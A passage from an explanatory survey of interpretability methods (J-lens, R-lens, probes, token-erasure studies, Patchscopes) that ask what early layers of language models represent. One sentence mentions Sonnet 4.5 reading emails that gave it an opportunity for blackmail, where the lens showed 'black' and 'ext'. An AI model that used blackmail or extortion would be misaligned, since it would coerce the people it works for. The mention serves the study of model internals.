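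Averaging over later positions has a separate purpose, which is to let the lens pick up words that the model may produce later but not immediately. For example, a model is unlikely to produce "money" straight after "pound", but it may well do so a sentence later. It is less clear how much the later positions add in practice, since the team's qualitative results held up when they measured effects on the present position alone.

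Computing the matrices takes one backward pass (the procedure that calculates gradients) for each number in the vector. A model with vectors of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, though researchers can run many at once. But on Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens averaged over as few as 10 prompts was better than both older lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and increasing the number of prompts to 1,000 improved it modestly.

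This comparison used six sets of prompts, each requiring a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the model has to identify Mars before answering "red". Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as found if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and varied k. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words.

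On the planet question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" until 58% of the way through the model, after which it also found "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onwards, with "Mars" lower on its list. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to expose the other lenses' weaknesses, so they favor the J-lens. But someone reading a single word usually wants to know whether the vector contains something beyond the word itself and the next prediction, and these prompts test that.

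### Only single tokens can appear

The J-lens gives each vocabulary token one direction, a row of the matrix W_U J_l, and scores a vector by how far it points along each direction. A concept without a single-token name has no direction of its own. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens listed "black" and "ext" (presumably the start of "extortion"), and a human had to work out what they meant. "Photosynthesis" appeared only as "phot". A currency name that the tokeniser splits also lacks its own direction, so its absence from a readout is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

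The vocabulary therefore limits what a readout can contain. Researchers who fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with many Chinese tokens, found that it often returned a single Chinese token meaning "what does it mean?" on ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that could have been prose. The English phrase takes several tokens, so a model with an English vocabulary could have a similar internal state for which the J-lens has no matching token.

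Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the model's vectors at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and rescaled the result to account for vector components that normally vary together. On 126 questions whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens's success fell sharply as the concept got longer, while the template lens's stayed roughly constant.

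But the template lens is built similarly to the tuned lens and has some of the same faults. It sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers, and a few irrelevant words appear near the top of its list in many transcripts. It also works only for words chosen in advance.

Even a list of whole words leaves out how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" in one readout don't show whether the model has represented a spider with eight legs or three separate ideas. At some positions the top tokens make no sense, even in the middle layers. They could be noise, pieces of a longer name, or content that people don't recognise.

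### The apparently empty first third

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In middle layers, the J-lens often returns related words, such as "whale" and "ocean" for "shark". Several measurements change about 38% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues place the start of a distinct middle band. Before this point, the J-lens scores do not peak sharply on a few tokens, and the number of token directions active above chance is close to zero, compared with about 25 in the middle layers.

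Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations. The J-lens may fail in the early layers because it relates every layer to the final one, and these layers are furthest from it. Or early vectors may contain nothing that the model both could put into words and uses in its computation, at least not in a form that a linear method can find. In that case, the first third of the layers would be doing lower-level work such as parsing.

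The measurements can't settle this, because Gurnee and colleagues computed all of them with the lens in question. One result gives some reason to doubt that lens. In early layers, the directions for the whole vocabulary occupy only a small part of the available space, so the J-lens can detect only what a vector has in that part. If "Japan" were stored elsewhere in the vector, the readout would look as empty as if "Japan" were absent.

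Averaging could cause such a collapse. A change made at layer 2 passes through many more layers than one made halfway through the model, and the context can alter its effect at each layer. If the effects differ enough from sentence to sentence, averaging will cancel most of them, even though each was real in its own sentence. But the collapse could also come from the model itself, if its later layers respond to only a few directions in early vectors.

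The J-lens also gives some readable output in this region. When Gurnee and colleagues put country names into ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the name began to rank highly after only a few layers. So at least the word the model had just read was available well before the supposed start of the middle band.

### The relevance lens

In August 2026 another group released the relevance lens, or R-lens, to test whether accumulated error was making early readouts look empty. The Jacobian for an early layer combines the local slopes of every layer after it. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from what a component contributes to the output. These errors may compound over dozens of layers.

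The R-lens uses the same averaging and output step as the J-lens but changes the backward pass in three places. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the whole. They do not affect the model's actual output.

The first rule concerns normalisation. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Making the vector slightly longer doesn't change this result, so the ordinary Jacobian, applied to (3, 4), gives (0, 0), as though the vector contributed nothing. The R-lens treats the 5 as a fixed number, so its map gives the correct output, (0.6, 0.8).

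The second rule concerns the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block. Many models use SiLU, which multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. For z = −2, the factor is about 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The slope at that point is −0.09, so multiplying the slope by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens holds the factor fixed at 0.12, so multiplying it by the input gives the correct output of −0.24.

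The third rule applies where the feed-forward block multiplies two quantities. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6. Ordinary gradients credit the full 6 to each, for a total of 12. The R-lens credits half of the product, 3, to each, so the total is 6.

The R-lens leaves attention unchanged. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, it applies the rules to every block and holds the routing fixed.

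*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) used a closely related idea to obtain an exact result. Holding the nonlinear terms, including those in attention, constant in the gradient calculation turns a modern language model into an equivalent linear system for a single input. The R-lens is not exact, because it averages over many inputs and applies the average to a new one.

The R-lens also loses part of the J-lens's original meaning. A J-lens score estimates how the output would change if the vector changed slightly, while an R-lens score is closer to the vector's share of credit for the output. The R-lens score is arguably better for finding out what an early vector contains, but a high score doesn't by itself predict what changing the vector would do.

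### What the R-lens found for single words

The developers compared the two lenses on five sets of prompts similar to Anthropic's: two-step factual questions, multilingual prompts, short passages that evoke an unnamed concept, misspelled words, and the first lines of rhyming couplets. For the first two sets, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. They measured pass@10, the share of cases in which the expected concept was among the top ten tokens at a given layer, and averaged it over layers and prompt sets.

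The R-lens showed no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It scored higher on all the others, both in the first half of the layers and overall, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token.

Because pass@10 here is an average over layers, a lens scores higher if it finds the same concepts at earlier layers, even if it finds no new ones. Earlier detection seems to account for most of the R-lens's advantage. The developers report that concepts the R-lens finds early usually appear in the J-lens at later layers, and they recommend the R-lens mainly for following a computation from layer to layer.

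Their examples show how large the difference can be for individual words:

| Word read | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | "basketball" | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | first place near layer 5 | never; rank below 1,000 |
| "aganst" | "against" | first place at layer 4 | never |

In a prompt that briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, the R-lens also had "physicists" in its top ten from about layer 6 to layer 17, while the J-lens never did. Many other early R-lens readouts were less informative, but their tokens were still related. For example, a Chinese token meaning "of colour" followed "color", and "fifth" followed "fourth". The J-lens readouts had far more unrelated fragments at these depths.

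The developers conclude that the claim that early layers contain nothing expressible in words is clearly false. They have strong evidence against a general version of that claim. The R-lens does not learn from labelled examples, so it was not taught that sushi is Japanese. In most of the models, removing R-lens directions from the first half of the layers also harmed answers more than removing J-lens directions did, which suggests that the models use some of what the R-lens reads there.

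But most of what the R-lens found early is lexical information. "Japan" is commonly associated with "sushi", as "Italy" is with "Verona", and the model could attach these associations to the token by simple lookup. Recovering "against" from "aganst" concerns the word's spelling. "Basketball" may involve more than lookup, because "Jordan" is also a country and a river. The prompt began "The athlete Michael Jordan", so by layer 4 the model may already have combined the name with the words before it. Running the same reading on "the river Jordan" would show whether "basketball" depends on that context or comes with the token.

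It is also somewhat unclear which layers link "sushi" to "Japan". The map for layer 2 stands in for every later layer. If those layers usually turn "sushi" into "Japan", the map may include part of that step and return "Japan" for a vector that contains only "sushi" so far. Most of the text used to fit the lens presumably has nothing to do with sushi, which limits how much of this association the average could include. Still, the risk is greater at layer 2 than at layer 20, because the map covers more layers. Applying the R-lens to the raw embedding of "sushi" would be one check. If "Japan" already ranked highly there, the reading at layer 2 would not be evidence that the first layers had made the link.

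The developers also compared the lenses with linear probes, small classifiers trained on a layer's vectors. For each of several categories, they trained a probe to distinguish ten concepts, such as ten famous athletes, and noted the first layer at which it was at least 99% accurate. They treated that layer as a rough limit on how early a lens could be expected to succeed. The R-lens came much closer to the limit than the J-lens, and for landmarks it succeeded earlier than the probe.

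That last result means the limit isn't a true limit, as the developers acknowledge. A successful probe also doesn't show that the associated fact is present, because a classifier can tell ten athletes apart by their names without any information about the sports they play. The comparison supports the claim that early vectors contain information the J-lens misses, but it doesn't show how much of that information goes beyond the identity of the word.

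### Replications on open models

An independent test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens almost everywhere. A coding error is unlikely to explain this, because the tester checked that setting the J-lens matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and that the gradients matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

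The main measure was the rank each lens gave the model's own top prediction, across 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave it a median rank between 1st and 43rd, depending on the layer. The J-lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers and between about 5th and 38th in the last two layers tested, and did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at 1 of 23 layers, but the difference was negligible (a rank of about 220 versus 221).

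The first J-lens used only 30 sequences, so the tester fitted another on 150. It still did worse at every layer, with median ranks of 11,184 and 12,717 at the first two layers. Leaving out the start of each sequence helped far more than adding sequences. The average early-layer rank improved from 8,320 with every position included to 1,937 without the first 16 positions and 408 without the first 32. Early positions, which include the attention sink, evidently distorted the average. The J-lens still did worse at all 11 layers under every setting.

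Replications on newer open models went better. One on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of Anthropic's findings with a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. The fit left out the first four positions because their vectors were unusually large. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, now provides ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest being Llama 70B.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied a J-lens to Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. Neuronpedia had fitted the lens on 616 Wikipedia passages. After "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The gain of about five layers is modest, and it comes well after the first third of the model, where readability is disputed.

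*JLence*, a reimplementation published on GitHub, has the most useful set of comparisons. It covers two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two Gemma-2 models (2 and 9 billion). One prompt called for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the J-lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" between 2nd and 4th in layers 7 to 13. The logit lens ranked "Paris" between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle layers and didn't recover it reliably until about layer 22. The J-lens also did better than the logit lens on this prompt in the other three models.

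### Model size, fitting data or metric

The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement. The main GPT-2 test measured how well each lens predicts the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at this on Sonnet 4.5. The test didn't look for intermediate concepts, so the J-lens's worse score doesn't show that it fails to find them.

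In the small Qwen model, which lens does better depends on the measure. The J-lens did far better than the logit lens on the Eiffel Tower prompt. But when *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction, the logit lens tied with or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. One prompt is weak evidence, but the difference makes sense. Many tokens in ordinary text are function words and punctuation, so an average over text is a poor measure of how well a lens finds words like "Paris".

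Next-token measures can also favor a lens that ignores the input. In another variation on the GPT-2 experiment, the tester kept only the largest 1% of entries in each J-lens matrix, and this version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, it returned only nine different top tokens, all fillers such as commas and spaces.

In a second GPT-2 test, the tester compared how much probability each lens gave to the next five tokens of the text. This measure is harder to dismiss than the first because it is closer to what the J-lens is supposed to capture. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. Probability heavily penalises a lens for being confident about the wrong words, so the J-lens might have done better if the tester had compared the tokens' ranks instead. Even so, a lens built to follow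 effects on later positions should have had some advantage.

The amount of fitting data probably matters less. On Sonnet 4.5, 10 prompts were enough to beat the other lenses, while on GPT-2, 150 made little difference. The choice of positions could matter more in some models than in others. Excluding the first few tokens didn't meaningfully improve results on Sonnet 4.5, but excluding the first 32 positions on GPT-2 small reduced the average early-layer rank about twentyfold.

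Model size may well matter too. In *JLence*, the J-lens matched the model's predictions better than the logit lens did on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but not on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. At layer 19 of the larger model, the J-lens's top token matched the model's 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The R-lens's advantage over the J-lens also appeared only above a certain size. But the J-lens did no better on GPT-2 medium than on GPT-2 small, though both are tiny by current standards.

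The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, whereas Belrose and colleagues reported failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. If GPT-2's intermediate vectors already line up well with its output matrix, the J-lens has little to correct and may mostly add error. The GPT-2 result may therefore depend as much on the model family as on the model's size.

A better test would give GPT-2 questions that it can answer correctly and that involve a hidden intermediate step, and compare how well each lens finds that step. If the J-lens did well, its apparent failure would be mostly due to the metric. If it still did worse than the other lenses, running the same test on small and large models from one newer family would help separate the effect of size from the peculiarities of GPT-2.

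## Probes, word assembly and generated descriptions

Every lens described so far ends with the model's output matrix, so it can return only tokens from the vocabulary. It also works best on content that the model might soon output. But a vector may hold information that no single token expresses, such as that an apple is edible or that "ort" is the second piece of a longer word. Probes can test for such information directly, and other methods have a language model describe the vector in sentences.

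### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a layer's vectors. To find out whether layer 5 distinguishes money words from other words, a researcher might label a few hundred words, run them through the model and save the vector h at each word after layer 5. Training then adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b until the following sum is positive for money words and negative for the rest:

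w · h + b

The researcher does the same for every other layer and compares the probes' accuracy on words left out of training.

Testing on new words is essential, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels on its training words. Each vector in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers, so a probe trained on 250 words has 3,073 values to adjust and only 250 conditions to meet. It can nearly always separate those words perfectly, even if the labels are random.

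Good accuracy on new words can also mislead. If most of the money words are short, common nouns and most of the others aren't, the probe can succeed by detecting short, common nouns. A more powerful probe, such as a multi-layer neural network, might learn to work out the property from the word's identity, in which case the knowledge would be in the probe and not in the model's vector. Many studies use linear probes for this reason.

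In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check called a control task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same vectors but gives each word a random label, so "dollar" and "giraffe" might be in one class and "euro" and "table" in the other. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label, which works when the test sentences reuse words from the training sentences. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. Scores of 85% and 52% would give a selectivity of 33 points, which is much better evidence despite the lower accuracy.

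Control tasks can show that a probe is memorising words, but not that it is detecting a property correlated with the intended one. A probe for money words that really detects short nouns would still pass, because random labels are unrelated to word length as well as to money. To rule this out, the researcher has to match the two groups of words for length, frequency and part of speech.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, adapted selectivity to properties that vary by degree, such as how concrete a word is. Their measure of success was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse:

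R²_selectivity = R²_real − R²_random

The random scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting them always raised the result. A real score of 0.40 gives a selectivity of 0.41 if the random score is −0.01 and 0.98 if it is −0.58. A layer can therefore look more selective just because the control probe did worse there, so it is important that Tikhomirova and Wulff also reported the uncorrected scores.

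### Where probes find a word's meaning

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) tests familiar categories most directly. Bogdan took 300 objects and 20 of the most common features from a study in which people listed the features of everyday objects, such as "is edible" or "is a fruit" for an apple. He gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B short texts such as "An apple" and saved the vectors at the object's name. For each feature and layer, he trained a support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples) on five-sixths of the objects and used it to predict the feature for the rest.

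Average accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7, fell through the middle of the model and rose again briefly in the last layers. The first few layers seem to make these features easier to read, since accuracy was higher there than at the input embeddings. Bogdan suggests that these early layers may be joining up names that span several tokens, and that the late rise may come from the model preparing its next-word prediction.

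This is good evidence that early layers contain familiar facts about an object. The absolute accuracies are harder to interpret, because a probe that always outputs "no" will score well on a feature that few objects have, and Bogdan reports no control task. These problems affect the comparison between layers less, since every layer had the same objects and labels. The probes may also have detected only that foods resemble one another. Words for foods occur in similar texts, so their vectors may lie close together, and a probe trained on "apple" and "bread" will then classify "cheese" correctly. That would still be lexical information of the kind the simple view predicts for early layers.

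Properties that involve more than one word peaked later. The probes could best tell whether two objects were related, as "church" and "organ" are, in layers 8 to 12, and whether a four-word analogy was valid in layers 10 to 15. When Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the object and read the vector at the last filler word, the probes still did better than chance, but their best layers were deeper. These layers held the same simple facts, carried forward from an earlier word, so greater depth did not always mean greater abstraction. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, relations and analogies had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. The double peak also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B but not in DeepSeek-V2.5.

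The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a layer has picked out the right sense of an ambiguous word, which the results above do not show. Each item is a pair of sentences containing the same word, and the task is to decide whether the word means the same thing in both. In 2024, researchers tested the 32-layer Llama 2 by measuring the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors at each layer, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They answered "same" if the similarity exceeded a threshold. They chose each layer's threshold using 638 pairs and tested it on another 1,400. Because they fitted only one number per layer, the method had little capacity to learn the task on its own.

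| Where the researchers read the vector | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the word | 12 | 62.9% |
| At the word's second appearance, after repeating the text | 7 | 68.4% |
| At the end of a prompt asking for the meaning in one word | 20 | 69.2% |
| At the word in BERT-large, which reads in both directions | 22 | 71.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, and people score about 80%. Llama 2 did worst at the word's first appearance, where it couldn't yet use the text that followed. Repeating the text made that context available and moved the peak in accuracy to layer 7, after which accuracy fell. At the token just before the repeated word, where the model was predicting that word, accuracy rose steadily with depth. In deeper layers, information about a word's sense therefore seems to fade at the word itself and build up at the position that predicts it.

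Looking up the token alone can't give a word's sense in its sentence, so an accuracy of 68.4% at layer 7 counts against the idea that early layers hold only the word and its fixed associations. That is still well below human accuracy, and which layer scores highest depends on the method. For the figures in the table, the researchers first standardised the vectors, because a language model's vectors tend to point in similar directions. Without this step, the best layer at the word's first appearance was 6 instead of 12.

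Tikhomirova and Wulff covered a much wider range of properties, training linear probes on ten models, five of them decoder-only, to predict 58 properties that psychologists have measured or estimated for English words. They summarised each property's profile by its centre of mass, which is the average layer depth, with each layer weighted by how far its selectivity exceeds the minimum across layers. The centre was early for word frequency and similar properties, and later for concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning. This order was broadly similar across models, with a rank correlation above 0.30 for every pair and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type.

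However, the differences in depth were modest. When the researchers averaged each word's vectors over 50 natural sentences, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90% of its peak through much of the network, so most layers contained most of the information. Isolated words gave later and more uneven peaks. The attention-sink effect may partly explain this, since an isolated word is in first position unless a start-of-text marker precedes it. In the decoder-only models, only 0.86% of the best layers for reading a word were in the last fifth of the network.

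### Building one word from several tokens

A probe for a word's meaning needs a vector that represents the word, but many words are split into several tokens. The Llama 2 tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens has a meaning related to north or east, so the model has to derive the word's meaning from the combination.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) expected the last piece of a word or name to keep a record of the earlier ones. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify nearby tokens, including the current token and the three before it, from a single vector. They tested the Llama 2 probes on 5,063 factual prompts that the model answered correctly, and separately on names and multi-token words from Wikipedia.

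At most positions, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell gradually with depth. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, accuracy on both dropped sharply around layer 10. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes could soon recover neither "Star" nor "Wars". The drop was smaller at the first and middle tokens of names, so too little training on names is unlikely to explain it. When a name was a single token, the probes could still recover the token before it almost every time.

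The researchers call this token erasure and take it as a sign that the model has replaced a list of pieces with a representation of the whole. They used it to score whether a sequence of tokens should be treated as a unit. At each position, the score uses the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probes' confidence about the two preceding tokens. At the last position, it also uses the drop in their confidence about the current token. Drops for tokens inside the sequence raise the score, while those for tokens outside it lower it.

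For example, Llama 2 splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". Suppose that at "rolling", the probes' confidence falls by 0.8 for "rolling", by 0.7 for "pat", and by 0.1, 0 and 0.1 in the other three comparisons, which involve tokens before the word. The score is then (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 0 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.26.

The score finds some plausible units but misses most multi-token words. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. But these made up less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. Some of the shortfall arises because the procedure kept only sequences that appeared more than once. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, few of the recovered sequences were words or names, and many were longer phrases or pieces of code.

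"Erasure" may also be too strong a word. The probes show that a particular linear reading of the pieces stops working, but the vector could still encode them in another form. The model can drop them from this vector without losing access to them, because later positions can still attend to the positions of "n", "ort" and "he".

### Split and misspelled words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the last token of a word comes to represent the whole word. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then classified each last token's vector as word or nonword by the labels of its four nearest neighbours, a method with no weights to train. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer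 13. Using the second-to-last token instead gave only 61%, so the signal depended on reaching the end of the word.

They then took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and artificially split them into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". If the model reassembles the word, the vector at "ts" should come to resemble the one for "cats". They tested this with a variant of the logit lens that uses the input embedding matrix in place of W_U, to read out the current word rather than the next one. The original word reliably ranked first from layer 8, and did so in more than 80% of cases at layer 15. For misspelled words, with a letter added, removed or swapped, the correct spelling ranked first in about 40% of cases, again peaking around layer 15.

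Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention first gathers a word's pieces at its last token and that feed-forward blocks then retrieve the whole word from an "inner lexicon". In two-token words, the last token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and only weakly after that. To test the role of the feed-forward blocks, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that decoded as the full word, found in about 5% of layers. The share of words recovered fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular, because the researchers used the same readout to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the damage.

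Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely. They too split single-token words, and they measured success by the cosine similarity between the last piece's vector and the intact word's vector at layer 30 of Llama 2 7B. Where the word was split made a large difference. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same next words as after "advanced", including "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word.

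Some of their pairs share a last piece. For example, the model reassembles "po" + "or" well but not "err" + "or". The researchers copied one component's output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and checked whether the vector now resembled "poor". Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, more than any other single component did. The same procedure on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only about 6%, so most of the effect was specific to split words.

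Other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", share the first piece "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to pass along which piece came before, while the feed-forward block combines that information with the current piece.

Busigin and Pinter dispute that the feed-forward block looks up a stored word. When they gradually scaled the block's output from zero to full strength, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the sudden jump they would expect from a lookup. But this test doesn't rule out a lookup, because scaling the output would have a gradual effect however the block had produced it. Varying the block's input and looking for a jump in its output would be more informative. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, since Kaplan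 and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word.

The two studies give different layers mostly because they measure different things. Copying a vector shows when the information needed to build the word has arrived, while decoding shows when the result comes to resemble the word's embedding. For words in two pieces, the vector after layer 2 already carried enough information to close 80% of the gap. Words in six pieces took until layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying information from the first. The depth also varied among the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. Models with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten.

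Both studies rely heavily on words that the tokeniser would normally leave whole, because only these words have a single vector to compare against. A model may handle a rare word such as "northeastern" differently.

### Looking up what goes with a name

Once the model has combined the tokens of a name, it can retrieve what it has learned about that name. Feucht and colleagues started from earlier experiments, which found that facts about the Space Needle gather at "le", the last token of its name. This is a sensible place for them because the causal mask prevents the model from using later tokens. At "Space", the text could still continue with "Needle", "Jam" or "Station", so facts about Seattle might not be relevant. Retrieval could begin sooner for a name that is predictable from its first few tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower".

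"Michael Jordan" shows how such a lookup could work. Attention copies the information that the previous token was "Michael" into the vector at "Jordan". A feed-forward neuron can then compute

max(0, m + j − 1)

where m is 1 if the previous token was "Michael" and j is 1 if the current one is "Jordan". The result is 1 only when both are present, and in that case the neuron adds a direction for "basketball" to the residual stream. Real models probably spread this work over many neurons. Others may add "Chicago" at the same time, because at "Jordan" the model doesn't know which fact the text will call for. Later positions can use attention to collect the one they need.

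This would explain why the relevance lens showed "basketball" at "Jordan" as early as layer 4. It also means an early layer can contain a fact unrelated to the next word, the kind of content the logit lens is least likely to show.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether retrieving a fact depends on assembling the name. Llama 2 7B gave the right capital for 95% of single-token country names, and for 88% after they split each name in two. Accuracy then fell to 41% when they removed the feed-forward outputs that decoded as the country, but only to 74% when they removed random outputs. This test measured the model's own answers, so it avoids the circularity of the "eating" test.

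Reading only the last token of a long name could miss some of what the model has stored about it, though. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-based models, probes identified drug groups almost perfectly from the sum of the vectors across a name, but did much worse with single tokens. Bogdan also found in informal checks that averaging an object's tokens worked better than using the last one. However, summing or averaging gives the probe information about every piece of the name, so the probe may partly be recognising the spelling.

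### Having a model describe a vector

A probe can test only for properties that the researcher has thought of. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed having a language model describe the vector instead. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and save the vector of interest, such as the one at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" after layer 3.
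2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. Run a model on the second prompt and replace the vector at X with the saved one, at a chosen layer.
4. Let the model continue and read what it writes.

The second model can be the same as the first or different, and the researcher can transform the vector before inserting it. The logit lens is a special case in which the researcher inserts the vector unchanged at the end of the same model. A Patchscope usually inserts it earlier, so the remaining layers can process it.

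When applied to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the method produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. A name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" should also suit the method, because "Wales" on its own names a country.

The model under study probably never represented Great Britain. More likely, the early vector contained little more than "Great", and the describing model completed it with a famous name that starts that way. The reading does show that "Alexander" was not yet available at "Great" in a form the describing model could use.

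Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The layers after the insertion can add information, so a description may include things that weren't in the vector. If the prompt is "The capital of X is" and the answer is "Paris", the vector may have contained Paris or only France. The method does guarantee that nothing else comes from the original text, since the second prompt doesn't include it. Using a stronger model to write the description, as the researchers did with Vicuna 13B for vectors from Vicuna 7B, gives more fluent answers but increases the risk of added information, because the stronger model knows more.

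One way to limit the problem is to ask for something the describing model couldn't easily guess. Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and inserted the vector from the last token of a multi-token word. To answer correctly, the model had to produce all the word's tokens from that one vector. With vectors from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 64% of the time.

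Comparing layers makes this result more convincing. The prompt and the describing model stayed the same, but the success rate rose sharply at around layers 3 and 4. If the model had been guessing "unhappiness" from its last piece, "appiness", it should have done about as well with vectors from layer 1. The result also suggests the pieces that seemed to disappear in the token-erasure experiments can still be recovered from the whole word, at least for a few layers.

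A failure is harder to interpret. The success rate fell after layer 7, but this may be because deeper vectors look less like the input the describing model expects, rather than because the word was gone. The same uncertainty applies to the 22.6% of words that the model could not repeat from any layer, which Kaplan and colleagues suggest may be missing from its inner lexicon.

The logit lens could not have found any of these words in full, because none of them has a token of its own. The two methods can be compared directly on next-token predictions. There, a Patchscope that prompts the model to repeat a token beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 onwards in all four models that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested. Layer 10 is about a quarter of the way through the 40-layer Llama 2 13B. On 12 tasks that involved extracting a fact or attribute, Patchscopes, which used no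 training data, did significantly better than probes on six and about as well on five.

More recent methods train the describing model specifically to describe vectors. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about vectors it receives as input. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn a vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. This should discourage descriptions unrelated to the vector, but it may not remove every invented detail. For example, a description that correctly names Alexander the Great could add a false claim about him and still allow a good reconstruction.

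Training can also teach the describing model which answers usually fit. In one informal test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained describers gave the same answer every time when the inputs differed from their training data. A stricter test would use facts that the describing model couldn't have learned in training. For example, the original text could introduce a baker called Alexander the Great and then repeat the name. If the description of the vector at the second "Great" mentions baking, and mentions the sea instead when the text is about a sailor, that information must have come from the vector.

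## Money words: what currency features in early layers show

When a language model describes a vector in sentences, it is hard to tell how much the describing model has added. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by splitting the vector into parts, called features, that researchers can follow across thousands of texts. Features are publicly available for every layer of GPT-2 small, and several concern money. Researchers can use these to check fairly directly whether early layers represent "pound" or "dollar" as currency.

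### Splitting a vector into features

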